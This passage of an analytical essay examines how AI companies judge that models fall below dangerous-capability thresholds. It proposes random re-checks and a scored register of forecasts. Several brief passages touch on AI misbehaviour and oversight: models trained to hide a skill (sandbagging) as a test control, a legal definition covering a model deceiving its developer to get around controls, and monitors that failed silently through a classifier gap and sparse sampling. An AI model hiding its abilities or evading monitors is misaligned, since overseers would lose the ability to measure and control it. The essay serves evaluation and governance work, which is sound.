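The evidence conflicts most sharply on o3, which outscored most virologists but did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group did no better on the main outcome, but succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Reviewers also disagreed about Anthropic's July models. METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the card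 concerns one model and the filing concerns expected progress. Anyone counting determinations would still have to decide whether to count these as one or two.

### Why zero out of 13 is not an error rate

Researchers seldom choose at random which determinations to re-check. Project Zero's researchers reran Meta's tests because they thought the tasks were unrealistically hard, and Righetti examined o1-preview because OpenAI's reasoning seemed weak to him. Most determinations attract no such attention. In early 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini and deep research Medium or Low in four areas each. It then rated o3 and o4-mini below High in three areas each. Of these 14 ratings, the laboratory trial is relevant to only the four about biology. Two of the others concern persuasion, which OpenAI has since dropped from its framework.

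Some mistakes also do not appear in a public list. On November 2, as Zinner noticed, Anthropic added to its filing that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards, but it did not say which assessment had missed the change. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months. That error concerned safeguards rather than capability, but it shows how long a company can overlook a problem in its own systems.

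Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the distortion that arises when only some results are re-checked and those are not chosen at random. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with prostate cancer screening. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his blood test is above a cutoff, so they learn little about how many men below the cutoff also have cancer. One remedy is to give more weight to the low-scoring men who did have biopsies. If a tenth of low-scoring men have biopsies, each cancer found among them counts as about ten. But the study, a simulation, found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives (cancers the blood test missed), because finding one more then changes the estimate enormously.

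A below-threshold determination corresponds to a low blood test result, and an overturned determination corresponds to a missed cancer. Reweighting can't help here because nobody has found any overturned determinations, and a count of zero stays zero under any weight.

Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had the bias and their authors had not recognised it. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

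*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that selective checking in medicine usually makes a test look better at catching disease than it is, because the missed cases stay hidden. With AI determinations, it can make the error rate look too high or too low. Suppose companies have made 100 determinations and 10 are wrong. Critics re-check the 20 that look most doubtful and find 6 of the errors. The error rate among the re-checked determinations is 30%, while the errors found make up 6% of the total. The true rate is 10%, but nobody could calculate it from those results without knowing how well the critics had chosen which determinations to re-check.

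The checks also differ in kind. The radiology article describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during later follow-up. METR similarly relied partly on the absence of public reports when it judged Opus 4.6, whereas a randomised trial tested the biology determinations. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that the bias from using different standards for different cases can run in either direction. So "held up" means different things in different rows, and the rows cannot simply be added together.

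### What a clean record can support

Suppose somebody did re-test determinations properly and found no errors. Let *p* be the true error rate, *n* the number of determinations re-tested, and *s* the share of errors that a re-test catches. Each re-test then has a probability *s* × *p* of finding an error. If the determinations are independent, the probability of finding none is

(1 − *s* × *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean record would be less than 5% likely.

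| Determinations re-tested, none overturned | Share of errors a re-test catches | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% |
| 10 | 60% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 45% |
| 2 | 100% | 78% |
| 2 | 60% | None below 100% |

If people re-test only 10 of 30 determinations and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 26%, because the other 20 provide no evidence about the rate. If one of the 10 re-tests found an error, and re-tests caught every error, the bound would rise to 39%.

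An upper bound shows which error rates the record alone can exclude, while a best guess also depends heavily on the starting assumption. For example, someone who began by thinking every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of about 8% after 10 perfect re-tests found no errors.

The 60% in the table is invented and is probably too high for some real checks. The laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds that a novice would finish the work. If crossing the threshold meant an effect of that size, 10 clean re-tests of the same quality would leave the upper bound at 72%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study that comes closer to the model in the table's first row, since it compared beginners who had o1 and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. But a small pilot could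 detect only a very large effect.

Capability tests can fall short in the same way. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged from all its evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment is reasonable, but a check without hard enough tasks can't reliably detect a wrong determination.

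### Determinations that fail together

All these bounds assume that an error in one determination doesn't make an error in the next more likely. In practice, a company's successive models go through similar tests, run by many of the same people, who share a view of what the threshold means. If a flaw in a biology test leads them to misjudge one model, it will probably lead them to misjudge the next.

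Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this. If determinations fall into groups of *m*, with a correlation of *r* within each group, then *n* determinations are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. For example, 30 determinations in six groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 30 ÷ 3, or 10, so the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 26%. If the determinations in each group are always right or wrong together, the 30 are equivalent to 6 and the bound is 39%.

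The record is much smaller than five independent checks, because four of the five determinations that held up rest on the same laboratory trial and the other rests on METR's review. If these amount to two independent checks, the upper bound on the error rate is 78%, even if both would have caught every error. If they would have caught only 60% of errors, the record can't exclude any error rate. Most of the determinations may well be right, but the evidence for that has to come from the details of each case, since the count provides almost none.

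The re-tests can also share a weakness. METR drew on its own May report about trends and earlier models for both its June assessment of Mythos 5 and its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. In September, it also relied primarily on information from Anthropic. If the May report was mistaken about the trend, both assessments could be wrong for the same reason.

Re-tests that share a blind spot are worse than re-tests that each miss some errors at random. Suppose a re-testing method has a 40% chance of being unable to detect a certain kind of error, and otherwise catches every one. On average it catches 60%, as in the table. But even if every determination is wrong, there is at least a 40% chance of a clean record, so no number of re-tests with that method can bring the upper bound below 100%. Ten re-tests using several unrelated methods could be more informative than 100 using the same one.

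### Unnecessary alarms

A company can also make the opposite mistake and restrict a model that is not dangerous. The best-known early case predates capability thresholds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was worried about misuse of the larger versions and wanted to learn from the smaller ones before deciding what to do with the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, calls this a staged release. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the second-largest version led it to reconsider.

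OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also had survey evidence that this version's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. People gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

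Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need precedents for handling risky research and had to start creating them.

Nobody can say strictly whether GPT-2 was a false alarm, because OpenAI had not defined what would count as too dangerous. The Middlebury study suggests that the feared ability was real, and the lack of known misuse suggests either that few people wanted to use it or that nobody noticed when they did. The staged release still produced some evidence, because OpenAI released one version at a time and each release was a partial test of whether the next needed to be held back.

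The precautionary biology ratings of 2025 are hard to check against later misuse because the safeguards stay on. According to Fortune, ChatGPT agent's safeguards include refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, that may be because the safeguards worked or because the model could not have helped.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model without safeguards would have a 30% chance of causing a publicly known attack within a year. Without safeguards, a year with no such attack would lower the 50% to about 41%. If safeguards prevent nine in ten of those attacks, it would fall only to about 49%, so a year without an attack reveals less about whether safeguards were needed when they work well.

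Safeguards do not hide everything a model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous biological information despite the safeguards. Few of them used Opus 4, however, so the figure is weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter protections. A controlled experiment with the safeguards off tests capability more directly, which is why the laboratory trial bears on Opus 4.

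Expectations may also produce false alarms. A month before ChatGPT agent appeared, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. People who expect a model to cross a threshold soon may be quicker to read ambiguous results as evidence that it has. But the expectation may be correct and lead them to prepare in time, as it did for OpenAI in cybersecurity.

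Even a high rate of false alarms would not show that the companies were judging badly, because a false alarm does much less harm than a miss. An unnecessary safeguard inconveniences legitimate biologists and costs the company money, whereas a missed threshold could contribute to mass deaths. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. If safeguards would prevent the harm from a miss, a company should apply them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 100 times *F*, this cutoff is about 1%. Among models with a 5% chance of being dangerous, 19 in 20 precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, but applying each of them would still have been the right decision.

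An OpenAI employee similarly argued that releasing ChatGPT agent without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, also praised the precaution.

However, if the assumed harm is large enough, this argument supports restricting every model, and people may stop taking warnings seriously if companies issue them constantly. But a company left to itself will probably make too few precautionary ratings, because it pays for its own safeguards while the public bears most of the harm from a missed dangerous capability. An error rate that counted unnecessary precautions and missed capabilities equally would make this worse by rewarding companies for avoiding minor errors at the risk of very harmful ones.

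### A random sample of old determinations

A fairer estimate would start with a complete list of below-threshold determinations, with one entry for each model and domain that includes the threshold's wording at the time. Someone independent of the companies would take a random sample from the list. Many determinations were easy because the model was far below the threshold, and including many of these would make the error rate look low without revealing anything about close calls. The sample should therefore include a larger share of the close calls, and the analysis should report them separately.

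Testers would then examine each archived model twice, once with the elicitation methods available when the company made the determination and once with current ones. Comparing the results would distinguish errors in the original determination from changes due to newer elicitation methods.

| With methods of the time | With current methods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Held up |
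| Below the threshold | Reaches it | Lapsed |
| Reaches it | Reaches it | Overturned |
| Reaches it | Below the threshold | Probably chance or a faulty test, since current methods include the old ones |

The organisers should publish both results, because the historical one alone would conceal that a model still in use had become more dangerous.

Old methods are hard to reconstruct. Testers can install software from the right month and set a budget at that month's prices, but they can't forget which tricks later worked. As a partial solution, they can write down their approach using only documents from the time, before they see any current results. One advantage of testing old models is that, without internet access, they can't have memorised the answers to tasks written after their training ended.

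The sample should also include models whose abilities the organisers already know, without telling the testers which they are. Including models trained to hide a skill would measure what share of errors the re-tests catch, replacing the invented 60%. Including weak models would show whether the testers raise false alarms. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a similar precaution in its retrospective tests of methods for estimating capability. It includes weaker models among the eight it takes from each half-year, so that a method can't do well by always guessing high.

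If re-tests catch 60% of errors, 49 independent determinations with no reversals would be enough to put an upper bound of 10% on the error rate. If re-tests catch every error, 29 would be enough. Re-testing that many is affordable in cybersecurity, where AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at a task. It is unrealistic in biology if each re-test needs 153 people and eight weeks, though a single larger trial could test several models by assigning them to different groups.

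The main practical obstacle to re-testing is that companies retire old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retirement. A third-party list, *Anthropic models*, also shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as retired, and these account for three rows of the opening table. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That makes re-tests possible, but Anthropic would still decide who could run them. Testers would also want the versions that hardly ever refuse, which the promise does not clearly cover.

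Outsiders could choose to test only models they can already run, such as gpt-oss-120b. But the sample would consist mostly of open-weight and recent models, and the error rate they found might not apply to the closed models that companies have retired. The retrospective tests in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* have a similar limitation, because the main analysis mostly uses models that show their reasoning.

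A random draw therefore works only if the companies agree in advance to supply any model that is drawn. If a company can refuse, it can withhold the models it has doubts about, and the sample is again selective. The organisers should publish every refusal and count it as a possible error. With five refusals in a sample of 49, as many as five determinations (about 10%) could be wrong even if every completed re-test found no error.

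## Keeping a register of determinations and scoring evaluators

A random sample would show how often companies have been wrong, but not whether they knew how uncertain they were. "Below the threshold" might mean that the evaluators saw a 1% or a 30% chance of error. If they recorded that probability when they made the determination, a later re-check could give them a score to use in adjusting their next judgment. A register would hold one dated entry for each determination, with enough detail for someone uninvolved to run the re-check.

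### An entry for Heron

The entry for Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, might look like this.

| Field | Heron's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 1.0, weights final on March 2; tested in a version that hardly ever refuses |
| Access | 200 vetted firms, on the developer's servers, no fine-tuning |
| Threshold, word for word | "Able to break into well-defended corporate networks without human guidance." "Well-defended" means fully patched, with staff watching for intruders. |
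| Determination | Below the threshold, March 14 |
| Elicitation and budget | One harness, three attempts per task, up to 10 million tokens per attempt; success rate still rising at the limit |
| Evidence relied on | 14 of 40 simulated intrusion tasks solved, against a cutoff of 20; no test on a full-sized network |
| Who decided | The chief executive, advised by a five-member safety committee |
| Dissent | One member thought a larger token budget would take Heron past the cutoff |
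| Chance that a re-check within 12 months overturns it | 8% (members gave 3%, 5%, 5%, 7% and 20%) |
| Chance that it lapses within 12 months | 25% |
| Predicted score on a re-test | 18 of 40 tasks |
| What would overturn it | Heron enters two of three named test networks unaided, within ten attempts at each, using methods public by March 14 and up to $5,000 of computing |
| Date of re-check | September 15, by an outside group; sooner if the score turns out to be wrong or a new harness adds five tasks |

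The 8% applies only if somebody re-checks the determination. Without that condition, a company could make a low forecast come true by ensuring nobody looked at the model again. Overturning and lapsing need separate probabilities because only lapsing depends on how fast outsiders improve the tools around Heron.

The developer has to decide in advance what would overturn the determination. If it waited until someone had used Heron to break into a network, it could always argue that the network was too weak or the attack too expensive.

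The members write down their numbers before discussing the case so that the most senior person's view doesn't influence them. Their average is 8%, which doesn't show that one member gave 20%, four times the average of the others. The company needs to know if that member proves right more often than the rest.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

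Suppose the August harness relied on a technique that nobody had in March, so that Heron's determination lapsed without being overturned. The committee's 8% for overturning then scores 0.08², or 0.0064, and its 25% for lapsing scores 0.75², or 0.5625. The member who gave 20% for overturning has the worst score on that question, 0.04. But only this member correctly predicted that a larger budget would take Heron past the cutoff, so scores from one case can't separate good judgment from luck.

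Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 determinations a 5% chance of being overturned, and re-checks overturn four of them. Those four contribute 4 × 0.95², or 3.61, and the other 16 contribute 16 × 0.05², or 0.04. Dividing the total by 20 gives a score of 0.1825.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for all 20 | 0.1825 |
| 20% for all 20 | 0.16 |
| 50% for four close calls, of which three were overturned; 5% for the other 16, of which one was overturned | 0.097 |

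The evaluator who said 20% every time got the average right but could not tell one case from another. The gap between 0.1825 and 0.16 is 0.0225, the square of the 15 percentage points by which 5% missed the true rate. The evaluator who picked out the doubtful cases improved the score by much more. Picking out doubtful cases is also more useful to a company that has to decide which models to put through a slow and expensive test.

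Average scores are easy to manipulate. If the company added 80 determinations about weak models, each given a 5% chance of being overturned, and none were overturned, the first evaluator's score would fall from 0.1825 to 0.0385 without any improvement in judgment. Companies should therefore compare evaluators only on the same cases.

The Brier score also barely penalizes evaluators who understate small risks. If the true chance of reversal is 5%, an evaluator who says 1% scores on average only 0.0016 worse per case than one who says 5%. A logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes understatement more. The penalty for a reversal is 4.6 for an evaluator who said 1% and 3.0 for one who said 5%. The gap between 1% and 5% matters in practice because a 5% chance of reversal, recorded next to a below-threshold determination,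 could be reason enough to apply safeguards anyway.

### How far the next estimate should move

If every case had a 5% chance of reversal and the cases were independent, four or more reversals in 20 would occur about 1.6% of the time. Four reversals are therefore fairly strong evidence against the 5% figure, but one fewer would weaken that evidence considerably, since three or more would occur about 7.5% of the time.

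The next estimate should be higher than 5%, and how much higher depends on the strength of the reasons for the original estimate. If those reasons deserve as much weight as a record of 1 reversal in 20 earlier cases, adding the 4 reversals in the 20 new cases gives 5 in 40, or 12.5%. If they deserve as much weight as 5 reversals in 100 cases, the total is 9 in 120, or 7.5%. Raising the estimate to 20% would give the original reasons no weight.

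The adjustment should be smaller when determinations share errors. Suppose the 20 determinations fall into four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Under the survey statisticians' approximation, they count as fewer than seven independent cases, and the 12.5% becomes about 9%. If each group were always right or wrong together, one wrong group would produce five reversals, and the chance of at least four would be about 19% instead of 1.6%. The evaluator should also look at why the four determinations failed. If they all depended on the same flawed biology test, the company should replace the test, and has little reason to raise its estimates for cybersecurity.

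Models change as well. A record built on models far below a threshold will make an evaluator overconfident about models close to it. If a company has since fixed its elicitation, its old record may understate how reliable its determinations are now. Both problems get worse the longer it takes to collect 20 re-checked cases, which would take years at the current rate.

Heron's entry includes a predicted re-test score because determinations are rarely overturned, while every re-test produces a score to compare with the prediction. Evaluators can therefore find out within months whether they habitually underestimate what better elicitation will do. Heron's developer predicted that the model would complete 18 tasks, and outside testers got it to complete 31. Five or six misses of that size in the same direction would be a clear warning, even if no model had crossed a threshold.

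### How well experts have forecast

No AI company has published a scored record of its evaluators' forecasts. The best substitute is research on outside experts, and the most relevant study is about virology.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both fields. The participants estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that risk would change in 13 scenarios about AI's abilities. They also predicted when AI would reach those abilities. In one scenario, AI outperformed the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3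 beat most individual virologists.

Most participants expected AI to match the top team after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute, which ran the study, thinks AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

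The mistake was about what models could already do as much as what they would do later. SecureBio, which created the test, was surprised to find that models had begun to outperform individual experts a year earlier. The right test could have shown this at the time.

An error like this can delay safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team, which most of the experts expected to happen in the next decade. They also thought precautions would work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk, if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

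Still, the study shows less about calibration than its headline suggests. A forecaster who gave an early date a 15% chance may have been well calibrated even if the ability arrived by then. Forecasts about dates also look too slow when researchers score them early, because abilities that arrived sooner than predicted already count, while those that arrive later than predicted can't count until the predicted date has passed.

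A second study by the same institute found errors in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices before those results were known. The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
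|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on uplift, which is what thresholds are about. Dividing the second column by the first gives a predicted uplift of 2.0 for the superforecasters and 1.3 for the virologists, while the actual figure was 0.8. The virologists were closest on this measure because they overestimated both groups of novices by similar amounts.

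Together, the studies suggest that experts underrated AI on written tests and overrated how much it would help people in a laboratory. No single correction, such as always assuming the model is more dangerous than predicted, would fix both errors. A register should score predictions about test results separately from predictions about what people can do with the model.

In the second study, 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. These answers were very close together given how imprecise the trial was. Some of the agreement may have come from forecasters copying one another, which is another reason for evaluators to write their numbers down separately.

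Parry and colleagues scored each person on 12 questions with a method that rewards ranges for being both narrow and correct. A single biology trial can therefore provide a dozen scores per evaluator, which partly makes up for how rare these trials are. Company evaluators may do better than these outsiders because they know their models, or worse because their employer wants to release the models. METR has found it hard to get calibrated answers from staff surveys.

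### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's periodic reports already contain several of the fields in Heron's entry. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must give its evidence and reasoning for each type of danger, disclose the existence of any redactions, and describe noteworthy cases in which it departed from the safeguards in its previous report. If a new internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model Anthropic has analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days.

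The policy doesn't require Anthropic to give a probability or say what result would change its mind. Employees' criticisms of a draft go to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish them. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it every year even if all its determinations were wrong.

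Even so, in August 2026 Anthropic corrected one of its own published ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. Anthropic had used classifiers since May 2025 to block requests for help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors that employed these people vetted them, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

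A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was nothing for anyone to notice. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 would have flagged a real attempt at misuse. Staff could have tested this by reading a random sample of the conversations it had not flagged.

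Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and that finding the gap made other unknown problems like it more likely. Evaluators should respond to errors this way, by correcting the specific case and lowering their confidence in the rest of the assessment.

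Nobody can score these ratings because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, they have no strict definitions. If "very low" had meant less than 1 in 1,000 a year, readers could tell how much Anthropic had changed its mind and whether the change was large enough. A register entry listing the February rating's assumptions might also have exposed the gap sooner, because an engineer can check in an afternoon whether "the classifiers run on all outside traffic" is true.

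Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons previously covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, so a register entry that recorded only "below the threshold" would be misleading.

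The report also contains rare evidence of dissent. Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft on misalignment, with access to internal messages and documents. According to the review, which Anthropic published, senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Readers still don't know how many people disagreed or what probabilities they had in mind.

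### What the law requires

The European Commission (2025) has published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is closer to a register than any company's policy is. A signatory must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, so nearly every assessment under the Code includes a below-threshold determination. Before selling the model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the company's conclusion and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which correspond to the register's "what would overturn it" field.

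The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and anyone with access to the estimates could score them later.

The Code requires a new assessment when a company has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident, a large change in the model's tools or computing budget, and better methods of testing. A harness like the one that got Heron into the networks could therefore trigger a new assessment even if nobody had used it to cause harm. Companies must also normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

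These rules don't require a company to score its past determinations. The closest provision requires the safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and the Code lists "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to consider. A company can't consider its historical accuracy without measuring it, but the Code doesn't specify how to measure it or require anyone to publish the results. The AI Office must also protect confidential information, so outsiders may never learn which determinations it has questioned.

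The Code gives outsiders some means of checking determinations. Signatories must offer enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

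Incident reports are due sooner. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code, notes that a company has two days to report that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to score its earlier determinations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

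California's definition of an incident mostly covers death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If a university laboratory showed that a released model could do what its system card had ruled out, that would overturn the determination but would probably not be an incident. The company would have to revisit its judgment only if its own framework required it. Even that duty is hard to enforce because, according to Stelling and colleagues, what counts as violating a framework is legally unclear.

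### Safety cases that reopen

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Below-threshold determinations usually support the simplest kind of argument, that the model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability. Some safety researchers propose "dynamic" safety cases, in which the developer links each claim to something it can monitor and reopens the argument when the measurement passes a preset limit.

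For Heron, one claim would be that no public harness gets much more out of the model than the developer's own did. Each month the developer could run Heron in the best public harness and reopen the case if it solved at least 19 of the 40 tasks, five more than in March. Methods already public in March were enough to solve 31, so the developer might well have reopened the case after the April run, three months before the outsiders did.

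Few companies have much of this in place. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of their review that covers measurable indicators.

Monitoring can also fail without any visible sign. During Anthropic's classifier gap, the number of flagged conversations on the contractor platforms would have been zero every month, the same as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. The remedy is to regularly send known dangerous requests through every platform and confirm that the system catches them. Sampling too little traffic can also hide harmful activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists one category of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including any of ten separate harmful actions.

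### Secrecy and legal exposure

Publishing a full entry for a real model could reveal to attackers which techniques nearly worked and to competitors how the company runs its tests. But most fields, such as the threshold's wording, the probabilities and the re-check date, reveal little that is dangerous. The company could publish those, seal the rest, and publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When the company releases the sealed fields a year later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are unchanged. Outsiders can't object to a badly chosen overturning condition in the sealed fields until it is too late, so an independent reviewer should read those fields at the start.

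Lawyers would worry more about the dissent, because if criminals used Heron to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would quote the committee member who gave 20%. Companies have already got into trouble for being candid. After Anthropic told Congress about the real systems its models had entered during tests, the office of US Representative Casar called the disclosure "troubling on its own terms" and criticised how long the first intrusion had gone undetected.

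A written forecast can also protect a company. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and a dated record of the evidence and the doubts is good proof of both. An evaluator who puts the chance of reversal at 5% should expect about one reversal in 20 such determinations, so a single reversal is not a sign of negligence. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and legislators could extend the same protection to register entries. Without that protection, this objection is serious, because evaluators who fear being sued will write 1% when they believe 10%, and their scores will then be a poor measure of their judgment.

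### Vague wording and excessive caution

A company that wants a clean record could word its determinations so loosely that no re-check could contradict them. The register's keeper can discourage this by scoring any determination too vague to resolve as if the evaluator had said 50%. The penalty is then 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for a clear determination that holds up after the evaluator said 5%. Before accepting an entry, the keeper could also ask two outsiders to classify a few imaginary borderline models, and return the wording to the company if they disagree.

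Companies may also change a threshold when a model is about to cross it. Mowshowitz expects them to do this whenever the crossing seems harmless. The old entry should stay open under the threshold's old wording until its re-check date.

The opposite temptation is to rate every model above the threshold, since nobody can then accuse the company of missing a danger. Scoring the evaluator's stated probability instead of the label removes most of the benefit of overrating. For a model with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, an evaluator who says 90% can expect a Brier score of about 0.77, where lower is better, while one who says 5% can expect about 0.05. The company can still apply strict safeguards at 5% without claiming to believe the model is dangerous. This works only if the re-checks include models that companies rated above a threshold.

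### Who should keep the register

The keeper needs no access to models and little technical skill. It dates the entries, stores the sealed ones, draws the sample for re-checking and publishes the results, including a list of overdue re-checks. The companies shouldn't do this themselves, because they could postpone an awkward re-check indefinitely. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks they reviewed gave internal auditors no role, so most companies would have no one inside to object.

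The EU's AI Office is the obvious candidate to keep the register, since it already receives Model Reports and could ask for a probability in each. But it would have to publish more than it does now, and it may lack the staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The UK's AISI has stronger technical staff but no regulatory powers, so it could not compel a company to file an entry. METR reviews companies on terms that the companies partly control.

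A regulator could require and hold the entries, while technical groups such as AISI and METR carry out the re-checks. The regulator, not the company, would choose which group examines which model. Anthropic's policy already has sensible criteria for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The technical groups should record their own forecasts before each re-check, because they can misjudge a model too, and a company that disputes their findings should be able to see how often they have been right.
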